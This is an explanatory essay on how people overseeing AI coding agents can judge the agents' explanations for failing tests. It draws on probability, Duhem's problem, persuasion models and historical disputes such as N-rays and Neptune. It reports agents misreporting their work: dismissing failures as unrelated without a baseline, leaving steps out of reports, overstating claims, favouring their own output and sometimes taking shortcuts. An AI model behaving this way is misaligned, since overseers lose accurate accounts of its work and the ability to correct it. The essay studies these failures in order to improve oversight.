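# Telling real anomalies from an AI's explanations for dismissing them

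## When a check and an AI's claim disagree

AI systems now write software, analyse data and run experiments, and the people responsible for that work check it with tests, measurements and repeat runs. When a check contradicts an AI system's claim, the system often blames a fault in the test or the instrument, and sometimes it is right. Scientists have long argued over explanations of this kind, because when a reading contradicts a theory, either one may be wrong. Anyone who signs off on an AI system's work has to decide how far to believe its explanation.

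In a small software example, an engineer asks a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself) to change how an online shop calculates discounts. The agent makes the change and runs the shop's automated tests, short programs that each compare one piece of the software's behaviour with an expected result. All pass except one, which covers the email customers receive after an order. When it finishes, the agent reports that the discounts now work and that the failing test is unrelated to the change and was already failing before it.

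The engineer did not watch the work and has never read the email test. The report may be right, since old test suites tend to collect broken tests that nobody has fixed. But the email prints the order total, which depends on the discount.

The report also combines two claims, "it was failing before" and "unrelated". A baseline run, which repeats the same test on the original code, can settle the first, at least if the test behaves consistently. It can't settle the second alone, because a test that failed last week when the mail server was down may fail today for the same reason and also because the total is wrong. *ANTE* (2026) quotes a coding agent that did at least report a baseline, writing that 13 tests fail without its change, all from network errors. Many reports give the explanation without a baseline. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did this nearly nine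 times in ten when their last test run had failed.

### What may be wrong

The overseer is the person or team who must decide whether to accept an AI system's work, here the engineer. A check is any test, measurement, rerun or outside record that the overseer can compare with a claim. A discrepancy is a disagreement between a claim and a check whose cause isn't yet known. People tend to assume a cause immediately, going straight from "the test failed" to "there is a bug" or "that test is always failing".

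The agent's own work is the obvious candidate for the cause of a failing test. Distance between the test and the code the agent edited is poor evidence that the failure is "unrelated", although that claim sounds safest when the two are far apart. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, dealt with tests that a code change had broken. The agent first ran a single group of tests and found one failure. It found two more, in a different package, only when it later ran the whole suite.

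The test may be wrong instead. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app that tracks the shows its users attend. Half of its test suite shared one test user. A correct change to the app came with an updated test that signed this user up for a show. Another test, which passed only if its show had exactly one attendee, then began to fail, although the feature it tested still worked. The phrases in the agent's report don't fit this case well, because the failure was new and the change triggered it, yet the app had no fault. A baseline run would have correctly pointed to the change, but it wouldn't have shown that the product code was sound.

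A check and a claim can also disagree because an assumption connecting them is false. A test result bears on a claim only if certain auxiliary assumptions hold, such as that the machine has enough memory, the database contains the right records, and a correct solution looks the way the test's author pictured it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from a widely used set of programming tasks. One task asks for a change in how a tool draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a working solution that names its function differently fails at once. The code is fine and the tests suit the original programmer's solution, but the tests wrongly assume that every correct solution contains a function of that name.

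OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. That figure does not describe the whole set, because the sample was limited to those tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later audited a successor benchmark and estimated that about 30% of all its tasks were broken. Some of the tests were too strict, and others were so weak that they let incomplete work through. These findings make it plausible that a test is at fault when an agent blames it.

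Industrial records show a similar pattern, although they come from large systems with a lot of equipment between the code and the result. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *What Causes My Test Alarm?*, studied more than 14,000 test failures at the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and sorted the causes into seven types: faulty product code, a faulty test, an obsolete test, a configuration error, a broken device, trouble in the environment such as a full disk, and third-party software. Product code caused 58% of the failures in one project and 28% in the other. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of car electronics in which mistakes in the tests or their specifications caused between 27% and 53% of failures. These shares vary too widely to assume by default that either the code or the test is at fault.

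More than one thing can be wrong at once, and people probably forget this possibility most often. In the Huawei data, testers who had found one cause seldom looked for another unless the test failed again, so the lack of failures with two types of cause is not good evidence that double faults are rare. Flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with nothing changed, also tempt people to stop at one explanation. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) points out that flaky tests can also detect real defects, so the claim that a test is flaky may be true and still not explain today's failure.

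A misleading check produces what experimental scientists call an artefact, a result that comes from the instrument, the sample or the procedure rather than the thing under study. WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result* describes work by the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen. They argue that an artefact arises when something disrupts the causal chain between the object and the reading, and that what counts as a disruption depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, kidney stones make sparkles on an ultrasound image. An anatomist would call the sparkles artefacts, since nothing in the kidney sparkles, but for a doctor looking for stones they are the finding. Meiklejohn's extra attendee is likewise an artefact if the question is whether the feature works, but a useful result if the question is whether the tests interfere with one another.

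A real anomaly is a discrepancy caused by a problem with the claim or the theory behind it. A dismissal is any explanation that, if true, means the discrepancy is no reason to doubt the claim. Many dismissals are correct, so the term is not a criticism.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An overseer makes a false dismissal by setting aside a discrepancy caused by a real fault in the claim. In the shop, customers then get emails with the wrong total. An overseer who blames the claim for a discrepancy that the check produced raises a false alarm. The engineer then loses an afternoon searching correct code or, worse, tells the agent to keep editing until the broken test passes, which may well damage working code.

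The time developers lose to suspecting good code is easy to measure. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that 328 of the 433 warnings in one set from automatic bug-finding tools at Tencent, a technology company, were false, and that developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to inspect each false one. That comes to about 55 to 110 hours. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) cites an industrial case study that attributed at least 2.5% of productive developer time to flaky failures.

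Even a baseline comparison can raise a false alarm. *JSC EWS blames the pull request author for pre-existing flaky test failures* (Roy, 2026), a bug report on WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, describes how this happened. The project's checking system ran the tests with a programmer's change and again without it. If a test that was already flaky failed on the first run and passed on the second, the system counted a new failure and attributed it to the programmer.

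False dismissals are harder to count because the harm appears later and often affects someone else. Habchi, Haben and colleagues (2021), in *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*, interviewed 14 software practitioners about flaky tests. One described colleagues who ignore a result "because it is just a flake, except it is an actual problem". Another, asked how her team found its intermittent failures, said they appear at the customer's site. After one complaint, she reproduced the bug by running the relevant test many times, so the test could have caught it earlier.

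The interviews also suggest that one mistake leads to the other, because people who have chased enough false alarms stop looking. A high success rate doesn't prevent real faults from being missed either. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) evaluated a program that sorts test failures from Google's Chromium browser project, 217,503 of them flaky and 2,320 due to real faults. The program labelled 76.2% of the real faults as flaky. Dismissing every failure as flaky would have been right about 99% of the time but would have missed every real fault.

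### When the explanation comes from the AI itself

The agent in the shop often knows more about the details than the overseer does, because it made the edits, read the error messages and ran the commands. In *Lessons Learned from Fixing Flaky Tests with Claude*, a programmer's account of working with Anthropic's model, Warne (2026) praises the model's skill at cross-checking log files and timestamps, but adds that because it is so often good, it is easy to assume that everything it writes is correct. When questioned, the model sometimes backed down, once with the words "So I was overstating it earlier".

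An agent's reports may not tell the overseer everything the agent knows. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes an agent that removed its own changes to try a baseline run, hit a crash before any test had started, restored the changes from backup copies and tried again. Its reports gave only the eventual baseline results. The omission may have been harmless, but an overseer with only the reports could not know that the agent had removed and restored its work, a step in which changes can easily be lost. Sometimes the omitted detail is what the overseer needs to resolve the disagreement. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) analyzed 300 unsuccessful attempts by coding agents. For at least 43 agents, their own test output named a test that later failed in the final grading, and the last mention of that test in the output showed a failure.

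An agent can also write a detailed explanation with almost no effort and without investigating. A human colleague who blames a timing fault in the mail server has probably spent an hour looking at it, so the detail in their explanation is a rough sign of work done. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that people in science could let persuasiveness stand in for evidence because persuasive things were hard to make, and that generative AI removes this difficulty. If the agent would have produced an equally convincing explanation whether or not its code was sound, the explanation by itself barely changes the odds that the code is sound.

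The agent is also explaining a discrepancy that calls its own work into question, which can matter even if it has nothing like pride. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models, which often rated the same output more favourably when it appeared to be their own. The effect was strongest for actions a model had just produced, and an agent usually explains a failing test right after producing the work being tested.

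None of this requires an intention to deceive. An agent may see a timeout in an error message, match it to the many harmless timeouts in its training data, and write "unrelated" sincerely, insofar as a model can be sincere. There is some evidence against assuming that agents intend to deceive. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 set-ups of coding agents on small jobs with a tempting shortcut whose result looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most of them never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. The trial was small and tested a somewhat different fault, so it is only slightly reassuring.

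Whether the agent is mistaken or lying hardly changes the engineer's immediate problem. The agent's explanation can be worded the same way in both cases, and the engineer still has to find out, from something other than the agent's confidence, whether the test would have failed if the discount code were right. Motive matters more afterwards, when the overseer decides how much of the agent's other work to recheck and whether a baseline run that the agent carried out itself is good enough.

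### Why look at old disputes

The engineer has to decide before knowing whether the AI's explanation is right. Old scientific disputes have been settled, so we can look back at which features of an explanation went with its being right. In some of them, explaining away an awkward result was correct, and in others it was a mistake. Around 1903 French physicists reported a new radiation, N-rays, and its defenders explained away other people's failure to see it, but the rays do not exist. In the 1960s chemists announced a strange new form of water, polywater, and sceptics correctly blamed contamination. Detectors built to catch neutrinos, elusive particles from the sun, kept finding too few, and people suspected the experiment for years, but the shortfall was real. Someone who knew only the N-ray case would distrust every complaint about an instrument or an observer, while someone who knew only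 polywater would accept such complaints far too readily.

People picked these cases because they are famous, which seriously weakens them as evidence. A dispute becomes famous by lasting for years, embarrassing someone or ending in a prize. A physicist who quickly finds and tightens a bad connector does not enter the history books, and neither does one who wrongly blames the connector and drops a true result. Famous cases can therefore show how a good dismissal differs from a bad one, but not how common either is. They probably also over-represent disputes that no quick test could settle, whereas many failing software tests can be resolved by checking the original code for a few minutes.

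Hindsight can also mislead. Once readers know that polywater was contamination, its critics look sharp, its believers look foolish, and every early warning seems obvious. At the time, capable people had reasons on both sides. A fair assessment of any of these episodes depends on what people could have known then and which tests they could already have run.

The evidence on telling real anomalies from bad excuses comes from probability theory, these historical episodes, some more recent failures of instruments and software, records of what AI agents do when a check contradicts them, and experiments on how people and AI judges respond to anomalies and excuses. Together, these sources support some working rules for an overseer.

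## How much an explanation should change the overseer's mind

When the email test fails, the engineer learns that something is wrong but not what. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same problem in 1906. To predict where a planet will appear tonight, an astronomer relies on Newton's laws, the masses of the other planets, a correction for the way air bends light, and a telescope that points where its dial indicates. If the planet appears somewhere else, the astronomer can conclude only that at least one of these assumptions is false. Philosophers use the name "Duhem's problem" for the question of which assumption to reject.

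The problem caused trouble for Karl Popper's view that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. The philosopher Worrall points out that Duhem had explained the problem in detail about thirty years before Popper wrote. W. V. Quine later put it more strongly, saying that we can test hypotheses against data only together, "as a corporate body", a phrase that Gershman (2019) quotes.

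An agent can therefore keep its claim without logical contradiction, whatever the tests show, by blaming enough of the tests. An engineer can just as consistently trust every test and always blame the agent. Neither policy is sensible, because some assumptions were less certain than others before the test ran. Probability theory can take those differences into account.

### Dividing the blame for a failure

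Suppose that before running anything the engineer puts the chance that the agent's work is faulty at 0.30, and the chance that the email test is faulty at 0.05. (These numbers are invented, like all the figures for the shop below.) Suppose also that neither fault makes the other more likely, and that the test fails if either is present. There are four possibilities:

| Work | Test | Probability | Result |
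|---|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 | pass |
| faulty | sound | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 | fail |
| sound | faulty | 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 | fail |
| faulty | faulty | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 | fail |

The three failing rows have a total probability of 0.335, and the rows with faulty work account for 0.30 of it. After the failure, the engineer should put the chance of faulty work at 0.30/0.335, or about 0.90. The chance that the test is faulty has also risen, from 0.05 to about 0.15. The two chances add up to more than 1 because the work and the test may both be faulty.

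Now the agent reports that the test is broken. Suppose this agent blames the test in 95% of the cases where the test is faulty and in 87% of the cases where it isn't. Multiplying the failing rows by these rates leaves 0.0475 for the two rows with a faulty test and about 0.248 for the row with a sound one, a total of about 0.295. The work is faulty in about 0.262 of that total, so the explanation lowers the engineer's probability that the work is faulty from 0.90 to 0.89.

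If the agent would offer an excuse almost regardless of the truth, that excuse should barely change the engineer's mind, however well it reads. If the agent blamed only 10% of sound tests, the same excuse would lower the figure to 0.56. The engineer therefore needs to know how often the agent blames a sound test. Researchers have begun to measure this rate, and a team could also calculate it from its own records.

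A baseline run is much more informative. Suppose it settles whether the test is faulty. If the test is sound, the work must have caused the failure, and the chance that the work is faulty rises to 1. If the test is faulty and fails on everything, its result is no evidence about the code, so the chance returns to its pre-test value of 0.30 rather than dropping to zero.

Even after the agent has proved that the test is broken, the work still has a 30% chance of being faulty, and the shop now has no working test of its emails. The engineer can easily miss this and may approve the change with some relief, because the agent seems to have won the argument.

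This pattern is usually called explaining away. Once an effect appears that either of two independent causes could have produced, evidence for one cause makes the other less likely. The failure raises suspicion of both the work and the test, and proof that the test is broken removes the suspicion the failure had added to the work.

The probability returns to exactly 0.30 only if the two faults are independent, and often they aren't. If the agent wrote both the test and the code, one misreading of the discount rules may have caused both faults. If the work is faulty in 60% of the cases where the test is, with the overall rates unchanged, proof that the test is broken puts the probability of faulty work at 0.60, twice its starting value. But an out-of-date test may be a sign that the agent did what the engineer asked, because a correct change to the wording of the email will break an old test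 of that wording. If the work is faulty in only 10% of the cases where the test is, the same proof lowers the probability to 0.10.

How the test is broken also matters. A flaky test might always fail on bad work but also fail half the time on good work. Once the engineer knows this, the chance that the work is faulty after a failure is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.35), or about 0.46. Proof of flakiness therefore lowers the chance well below 0.90, but it remains higher than the 0.30 from before the test ran.

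### Why astronomers kept Newton

In the shop, the failure counts mostly against the work. But a failed prediction can also leave a theory almost untouched. Dorling (1982), *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, restates a 1979 analysis of a case where this was rational. Astronomers knew that the moon was very slowly speeding up. The French mathematician Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, which they took as a triumph for the theory. In the nineteenth century, the English astronomer John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, which turned the same observations into evidence against Newton. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and kept Newton's theory. They gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar effects changed the Earth's rotation too little to affect their measurements.

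Dorling supposed that a typical astronomer of the time gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.90 and the auxiliary assumption 0.60. By his formulas, the conflict with the moon's observed motion lowers these to 0.897 and 0.003. The assumption's probability falls much further because rejecting Newton's theory would hardly have helped explain the motion. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of the probability an astronomer gave to rival theories went to ones that would produce such an effect.

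Dorling shows that even if the assumption starts with a probability of 0.99, well above that of Newton's theory, it still falls to 0.165, while the theory falls to 0.75. How well the alternatives explain the result therefore matters more than which hypothesis seemed more probable beforehand. Dorling's opposite example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall. Many rival theories would have led people to expect a rise, so the failed prediction seriously damaged Marx's theory.

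A failing software test usually resembles the case of Marx more than that of the moon, since faulty code easily explains a failing test. It would resemble the moon if hardly any mistake in the discount code could affect the email. If only 2% of the possible faults in the work would make this test fail, the probability that the work is at fault would be 0.37 rather than 0.90, and most of the blame would fall on the test. The agent is claiming roughly this when it writes "unrelated", and the argument is strong when the claim is true. Here the claim is probably false, because the email prints the order total.

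Michael Strevens (2001) proposed a simpler rule for Duhem's problem, for a scientist who learns only that the claim and the auxiliary assumption are not both true. If the claim had probability *c*, the assumption had probability *a*, and the two were independent, the rule multiplies *c* by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *ac*). The claim loses more probability the more the scientist trusted the assumption. In the shop, *c* is 0.70 and *a* is 0.95, so the chance that the work is sound falls to about 0.10. The table gives the same answer because, in that invented set-up, the failure means exactly that the work or the test is faulty.

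Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that real results usually do more than refute the combination of a theory and its auxiliary assumptions. Dorling's example shows how much this can matter. From his starting figures, Strevens's rule would lower the probability of Newton's theory from 0.90 to 0.78, because it ignores how badly the rival theories predicted the result. Strevens offered his rule as an account of only the part of the effect that comes from refuting the combination, so the objection is mainly that the rule may leave out a lot.

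The details of a failure can even favour the claim. Dorling describes an experiment by Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas, who tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating currents. The result differed from the prediction by a factor of two, yet physicists took it as good support, because without such currents nobody would have expected anything close to it. An engineer who checks only whether a test passed misses these details. A total that is wrong by exactly the discount suggests a fault in the discount code, while a refused connection to the mail server suggests a fault elsewhere.

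The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects the whole approach. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, she argues that such reconstructions do not settle which hypothesis scientists ought to blame, and that scientists often solve the problem in practice by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010), a paper in Popper's tradition, also argues that auxiliary assumptions can gain or lose support when tested separately. Hartmann (2024) defends probabilistic methods but also has doubts about Dorling's solution as history, and mentions Mayo's name for it, "Dorling's Homework Problem".

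Mayo has a point about the inputs, since no engineer knows that the chance of faulty work is 0.30. But the two sides hardly differ on what to do next, because the worked example also supports testing the auxiliary assumption directly.

### Evidence that someone has chosen

An agent that says a test is broken usually quotes an error message or a line from a log, and the quote is often real. The engineer can confirm that the quoted line exists, but the agent chose it from perhaps thousands of others.

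Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the difficulty with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, the two possibilities being equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky argues that the chance that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

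The same words can support very different conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker picked those three flips before looking, the chance that the coin favours heads is 0.89. If the speaker reports three randomly chosen heads whenever there are at least three, the chance is only 0.59, since either kind of coin usually gives at least three heads in ten flips. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 0.06.

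How much a quoted timeout should count, then, depends on whether the agent would have found something equally good if the test had been sound. In a large log it probably would. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Bottom Line* contrasts a curious inquirer, who examines some boxes and then writes down which one probably holds a diamond, with a clever arguer, whose conclusion depends on which box's owner paid more. An agent that writes "unrelated" first and looks for support afterwards produces the same kind of evidence as the arguer, even if nobody pays it to defend its code and it has no wish to mislead anyone.

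In a comment under the 2007 post, Yudkowsky notes that a listener's belief should rise while a clever arguer keeps producing points and drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows that no more are coming. An engineer could use this by asking the agent for every reason to think that the test is broken. If the agent offers only one old warning message, the engineer should become less confident in its explanation.

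The engineer should still take what the agent writes into account. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against dismissing an unwelcome argument just because someone selected it. A fact is still true if the agent picked it, and an engineer who already knows the test and the code well has less reason to worry about what the agent left out.

Another 2007 post by Yudkowsky, *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, is about explanations that don't quite fit. A stranger in a chat room said that a friend with sudden chest pains had called an ambulance, and that the paramedics had told the friend it was nothing and left. As far as Yudkowsky knew, paramedics always take such callers to hospital. The friend had made the story up, but Yudkowsky decided that the paramedics must have had good reasons, even though the fit felt "a little forced".

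It is hard to draw a simple rule from the story because the anomaly wasn't real. Yudkowsky stretched what he knew to explain a false report, when he should have concluded that either his understanding or the report was wrong and left the matter open. The post's broader point is that someone who can explain every possible outcome equally well knows nothing about which will happen. This applies to an agent that could have explained the opposite test result just as easily. A commenter objected that people remember the hunches that came true and forget the rest. That seems right, so a forced explanation is a reason to run another test, but it doesn't settle whether the anomaly is real.

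### Readings made to fit the result

Besides selecting facts, a speaker can mislead by showing all the facts and supplying an interpretation. The economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) built a mathematical theory of this in *Using Models to Persuade*, where a persuader sees the data and then offers the listener a way to interpret it.

Suppose the email test runs five times on the same code, failing twice and then passing three times. The engineer assumes the test has a fixed chance of passing and, before the runs, treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the five runs, the chance that the next one passes is 4/7, or 57%. The agent then suggests that the mail server was still starting up during the first two runs, so only the last three count. If that is right, the chance is 4/5, or 80%.

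The agent's reading also fits the results better. This exact sequence has a probability of 1 in 60 (1.7%) with a fixed chance of passing, and 1 in 12 (8.3%) with a fresh start after the second run. An engineer who prefers whichever reading makes the results less surprising will prefer the agent's, even if the server never changed. The arithmetic comes from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, whose example is an investor judging an entrepreneur who had two failed companies and then three successful ones.

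The fivefold advantage is overstated, because the agent chose where to cut the sequence after seeing the results. It could have cut after the first, second, third or fourth run. Averaged over all four places, the probability of the results is about 3.8%, which is only 2.3 times their probability if nothing changed. If the engineer had thought beforehand that there was a one in ten chance of such a change, the chance should now be about one in five. The agent may still be right about the server, but the pattern of passes and failures is weak evidence, and the server's log would be much better.

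Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that a persuader can't make people believe just anything by this method, because a reading that fits the data very well can't also change beliefs very much. A reading that doubles the probability of some possibility, for instance, can give the data a probability of at most one half. In one of their examples, a broker wants to sell a client an investment fund. The client thinks that 20% of such funds are good and that a fund has a 35% chance of high returns in a given year. After one year of high returns, no reading that fits at least as well as the client's own can raise the chance that this fund is good above 20/35, or about 57%.

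A dismissal gets around this limit because it doesn't need to change anyone's earlier beliefs. The engineer thought the email test had a 0.335 chance of failing. "That test always fails" gives the failure a probability of 1 and returns the engineer's estimate for the work to 0.30, where it was that morning. Someone who judges explanations only by how well they account for the result will find this one hard to beat. But that standard ignores how unlikely the explanation was before the failure, when the engineer gave it a probability of 0.05.

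In the theory, listeners leave this out. They compare the interpretations they hear only by how well they fit the data, don't come up with their own, and make no allowance for the speaker's interests or opportunity to tailor a story to the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume this behaviour rather than test it, though they report that their main results hold when listeners are somewhat more sceptical. How far real people behave this way is a question for experiments.

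One precaution is to have the agent commit before the run to what a failure would mean. Aina's *Tailored Stories* extends the theory to persuaders who must offer their interpretations without knowing what the listener will observe. They can still persuade the listener to some extent by offering several interpretations at once, so the precaution probably works best if the agent has to commit to one.

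### When a rescue earns support

Scientists call a change to a theory ad hoc when its only purpose is to explain away an awkward result. Popper accepted a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it made the theory easier to refute, by ruling out something the theory had previously allowed. His colleague Imre Lakatos looked at whole series of such changes. He called a research programme progressive if its changes predicted new facts and some of those predictions came true, and degenerating if they only accommodated unfavourable results after the fact.

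In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that all the planets were known. By itself this was just an excuse, but Le Verrier also calculated where the unknown planet should be. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position on his first night of looking. A random guess along the band of sky where planets move would come that close about once in 180 tries. Gershman uses Neptune to argue that saving a theory with a new auxiliary hypothesis can lead to discoveries, although psychologists commonly treat such resistance to giving up a theory as a flaw in reasoning.

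In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit slowly rotates around the sun faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century on modern figures. He proposed one or more unseen bodies closer to the sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a small planet cross the sun's face, and Le Verrier calculated its orbit and predicted further crossings. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades, but nobody could confirm the occasional sightings. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet, showing that this time the error was in Newton's theory.

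Le Verrier proposed both Neptune and Vulcan as unseen planets that would explain orbital anomalies, and both proposals gave astronomers a place to look. He had just succeeded with Uranus, so he had good reason to try the same kind of explanation again. Vulcan became an ad hoc excuse later, when its supporters could explain each missed sighting (the planet was too small, or the orbit was slightly off) without predicting anything that anyone then saw.

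The distinction can't be applied mechanically. Mayo (1996) notes in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that Lakatos conceded scientists can defend any core theory "progressively" if they choose suitable auxiliary hypotheses. A rescue that predicts something new deserves more belief in proportion to how surprising the prediction was, so it deserves hardly any more if the predicted result was likely anyway.

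The engineer can test the agent's explanation that the mail server was down by checking its predictions, some of which are more useful than others. If the server was down, other tests that use it should have failed in the same few minutes. Finding that they did would support the explanation, but it would leave the engineer as suspicious of the discount code as before the email test failed. The explanation also implies that the email test will pass if the engineer replaces the server with a simple stand-in. That run also checks the order total, so a pass would support both the agent's explanation and its work. A failure would suggest that the code is at fault, or at least that the server isn't.

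### Trusting an instrument without trusting its result

All this assumes that someone can find out whether the test is faulty, which is hard in some scientific disputes. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium bars had picked up gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Their detectors might have been worse than Weber's, or Weber's might have been recording noise. Physicists could have told good detectors from bad ones more easily if they had known whether there were waves to detect, but they needed a good detector to find that out.

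The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied the dispute, called this circle the experimenters' regress. *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin, 1999) summarizes it by saying that a correct outcome is one that comes from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. According to *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017), Collins concluded that calibrating an instrument can't break the circle by itself, and that scientists break it through agreement that comes from outside the experiment.

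A coding agent uses the same circular reasoning when its only evidence that a test is broken is that the test fails on code the agent considers correct. An engineer also reasons in a circle when they reject the code only because it fails a test that nobody has examined.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of experiments, replied that physicists have ways to judge an instrument that don't depend on the disputed result. Weber's critics sent electrical pulses of known strength into the detectors and found that their own method of analysis picked out the pulses better than Weber's did. By 1975 most physicists had concluded that the evidence didn't support Weber's claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* sets out Franklin's strategies for showing that a result is sound:

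- Calibrate the apparatus by showing that it reproduces something already well understood.
- Check that expected artefacts appear. Researchers who had to dissolve a substance or mix it with oil to measure its infrared spectrum expected to see the spectrum of the solvent or the oil as well.
- Rule out other explanations. Scientists who reported electrical discharges in Saturn's rings argued that faulty data transmission, lightning, dust and the surroundings of the planet couldn't have produced the signals. Two spacecraft also recorded the same thing.
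- Look at the pattern of the results themselves. A bad telescope might have shown Galileo false specks near Jupiter, but hardly specks that moved like orbiting moons.
- Explain the result with a theory that has independent support.
- Use an apparatus that works on well-established principles.
- Show statistically that chance is unlikely to have produced the result.

These strategies give good reasons to believe a result but don't guarantee that it is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the list is incomplete, that no fixed combination of the strategies is enough, and that physicists have used them to support results that later turned out to be wrong. Still, the strategies seem to answer the strong form of Collins's argument, because most of them don't require prior agreement about whether the waves exist.

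Several of these checks are easy to run in software. The engineer can calibrate the email test by giving it an order whose correct total is known, then deliberately making the total wrong to see whether the test fails. But calibration can mislead when the test signal differs from the real one. Weber could object that electrical pulses were a poor substitute for real gravitational waves, and the objection wasn't absurd, since a detector may respond well to one kind of signal and badly to another. Similarly, if the engineer calibrates the email test with an order that has no discount, a correct result is little evidence that the test works on discounted orders.

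## N-rays and the excuses that protected a false discovery

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in eastern France, announced a new kind of radiation that he said made faint lights slightly brighter. He named it N-rays, after the town. Other physicists repeated his experiments and later proposed blind tests, in which the observer doesn't know whether the rays are present. Many skilled people, including Lord Kelvin in Britain and Heinrich Rubens in Germany, could not detect the rays. Blondlot and his supporters blamed the observers' eyes. They were wrong to dismiss these failures, because the rays do not exist.

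The idea of N-rays was reasonable at first. Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays in 1895 and Henri Becquerel had discovered radioactivity a year later, so physicists half expected to find other kinds of radiation. As Blondlot explains in *"N" Rays* (Blondlot, 1905), the English edition of his papers, he was studying X-rays with a small electric spark when a quartz prism seemed to bend whatever was brightening the spark. Nobody had managed to bend X-rays with a prism, so if the spark really did change, he was right to conclude that the X-ray tube was also giving off something else.

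### A detector that depended on eyesight

For many of the later experiments, Blondlot put a gas mantle or a Nernst lamp (an early electric lamp with a ceramic filament) inside an iron lantern. An aluminium window blocked the light and supposedly let the rays through to an aluminium lens, which focused them, or an aluminium prism, which spread them into a spectrum. He searched for the rays by moving a small spark, or a narrow strip of calcium sulphide that glowed faintly after exposure to sunlight, and looking for places where it brightened. He also blocked the path with lead, wet cardboard or his hand and watched for the glow to fade.

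These measurements depended on someone judging by eye, in the dark, whether a very faint glow had changed. The eye is a poor instrument for this because it grows more sensitive over many minutes in the dark, so a steady glow can seem to brighten, and it leaves no reading that anyone can check later. Ramsey and Haseman, in *An Investigation of N-Rays*, describe months of failed attempts in America in 1904, during which their glowing spot sometimes seemed to brighten and then move around in a circle. The observer also usually knew whether the rays were on, often because his own hand was blocking them. German physicists who repeated one of the experiments found that people in near darkness thought they saw their own moving hand just as well when a sheet of paper hid it.

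Blondlot took precautions, and his results agreed closely with one another. For one component of the rays, he measured aluminium's refractive index as 1.68 with a prism and 1.66 to 1.67 with a lens. But both measurements relied on the same kind of judgement by eye, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rays were real.

Blondlot also tried detectors that didn't require him to judge brightness by eye, and they registered nothing. One was a thermopile, which measures radiant heat and could detect a candle 12 metres away. The other measured the electrical resistance of a glowing wire, which didn't change even when the wire looked brighter to him. He had checked that both instruments were sensitive enough. He concluded that the rays brighten things without heating them, but he could also have questioned whether anything had brightened.

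### Rules that made failure harmless

Blondlot tells observers not to strain their eyes or look straight at the glow, to keep quiet and to avoid tobacco smoke. He warns that this takes practice, and that "Some people, in fact, never succeed." Some of the advice is sound. Astronomers look slightly to one side of a faint star because the outer part of the retina works better in dim light, and people differ in how well they see in the dark.

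The warning makes each failure to see the rays weaker evidence against them. Suppose, using invented figures, that nine skilled observers in ten would see the rays if they existed, and that nobody would see anything if they didn't. Each observer who sees nothing then cuts the odds in favour of the rays to a tenth of what they were. If instead only one observer in ten could ever see the rays, one failure cuts the odds only to nine tenths, and ten independent failures still leave them at about a third of their starting value. If Blondlot could raise the share of hopeless observers after every failure, no number of failures would count against him.

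Blondlot had earlier made a riskier prediction. In November 1903 he wrote that with a 200-watt Nernst lamp, anyone should be able to see the effect easily at the first attempt. Ramsey and Haseman tried a Nernst lamp and again found nothing. Given Blondlot's prediction, a result like that should have badly weakened his claim.

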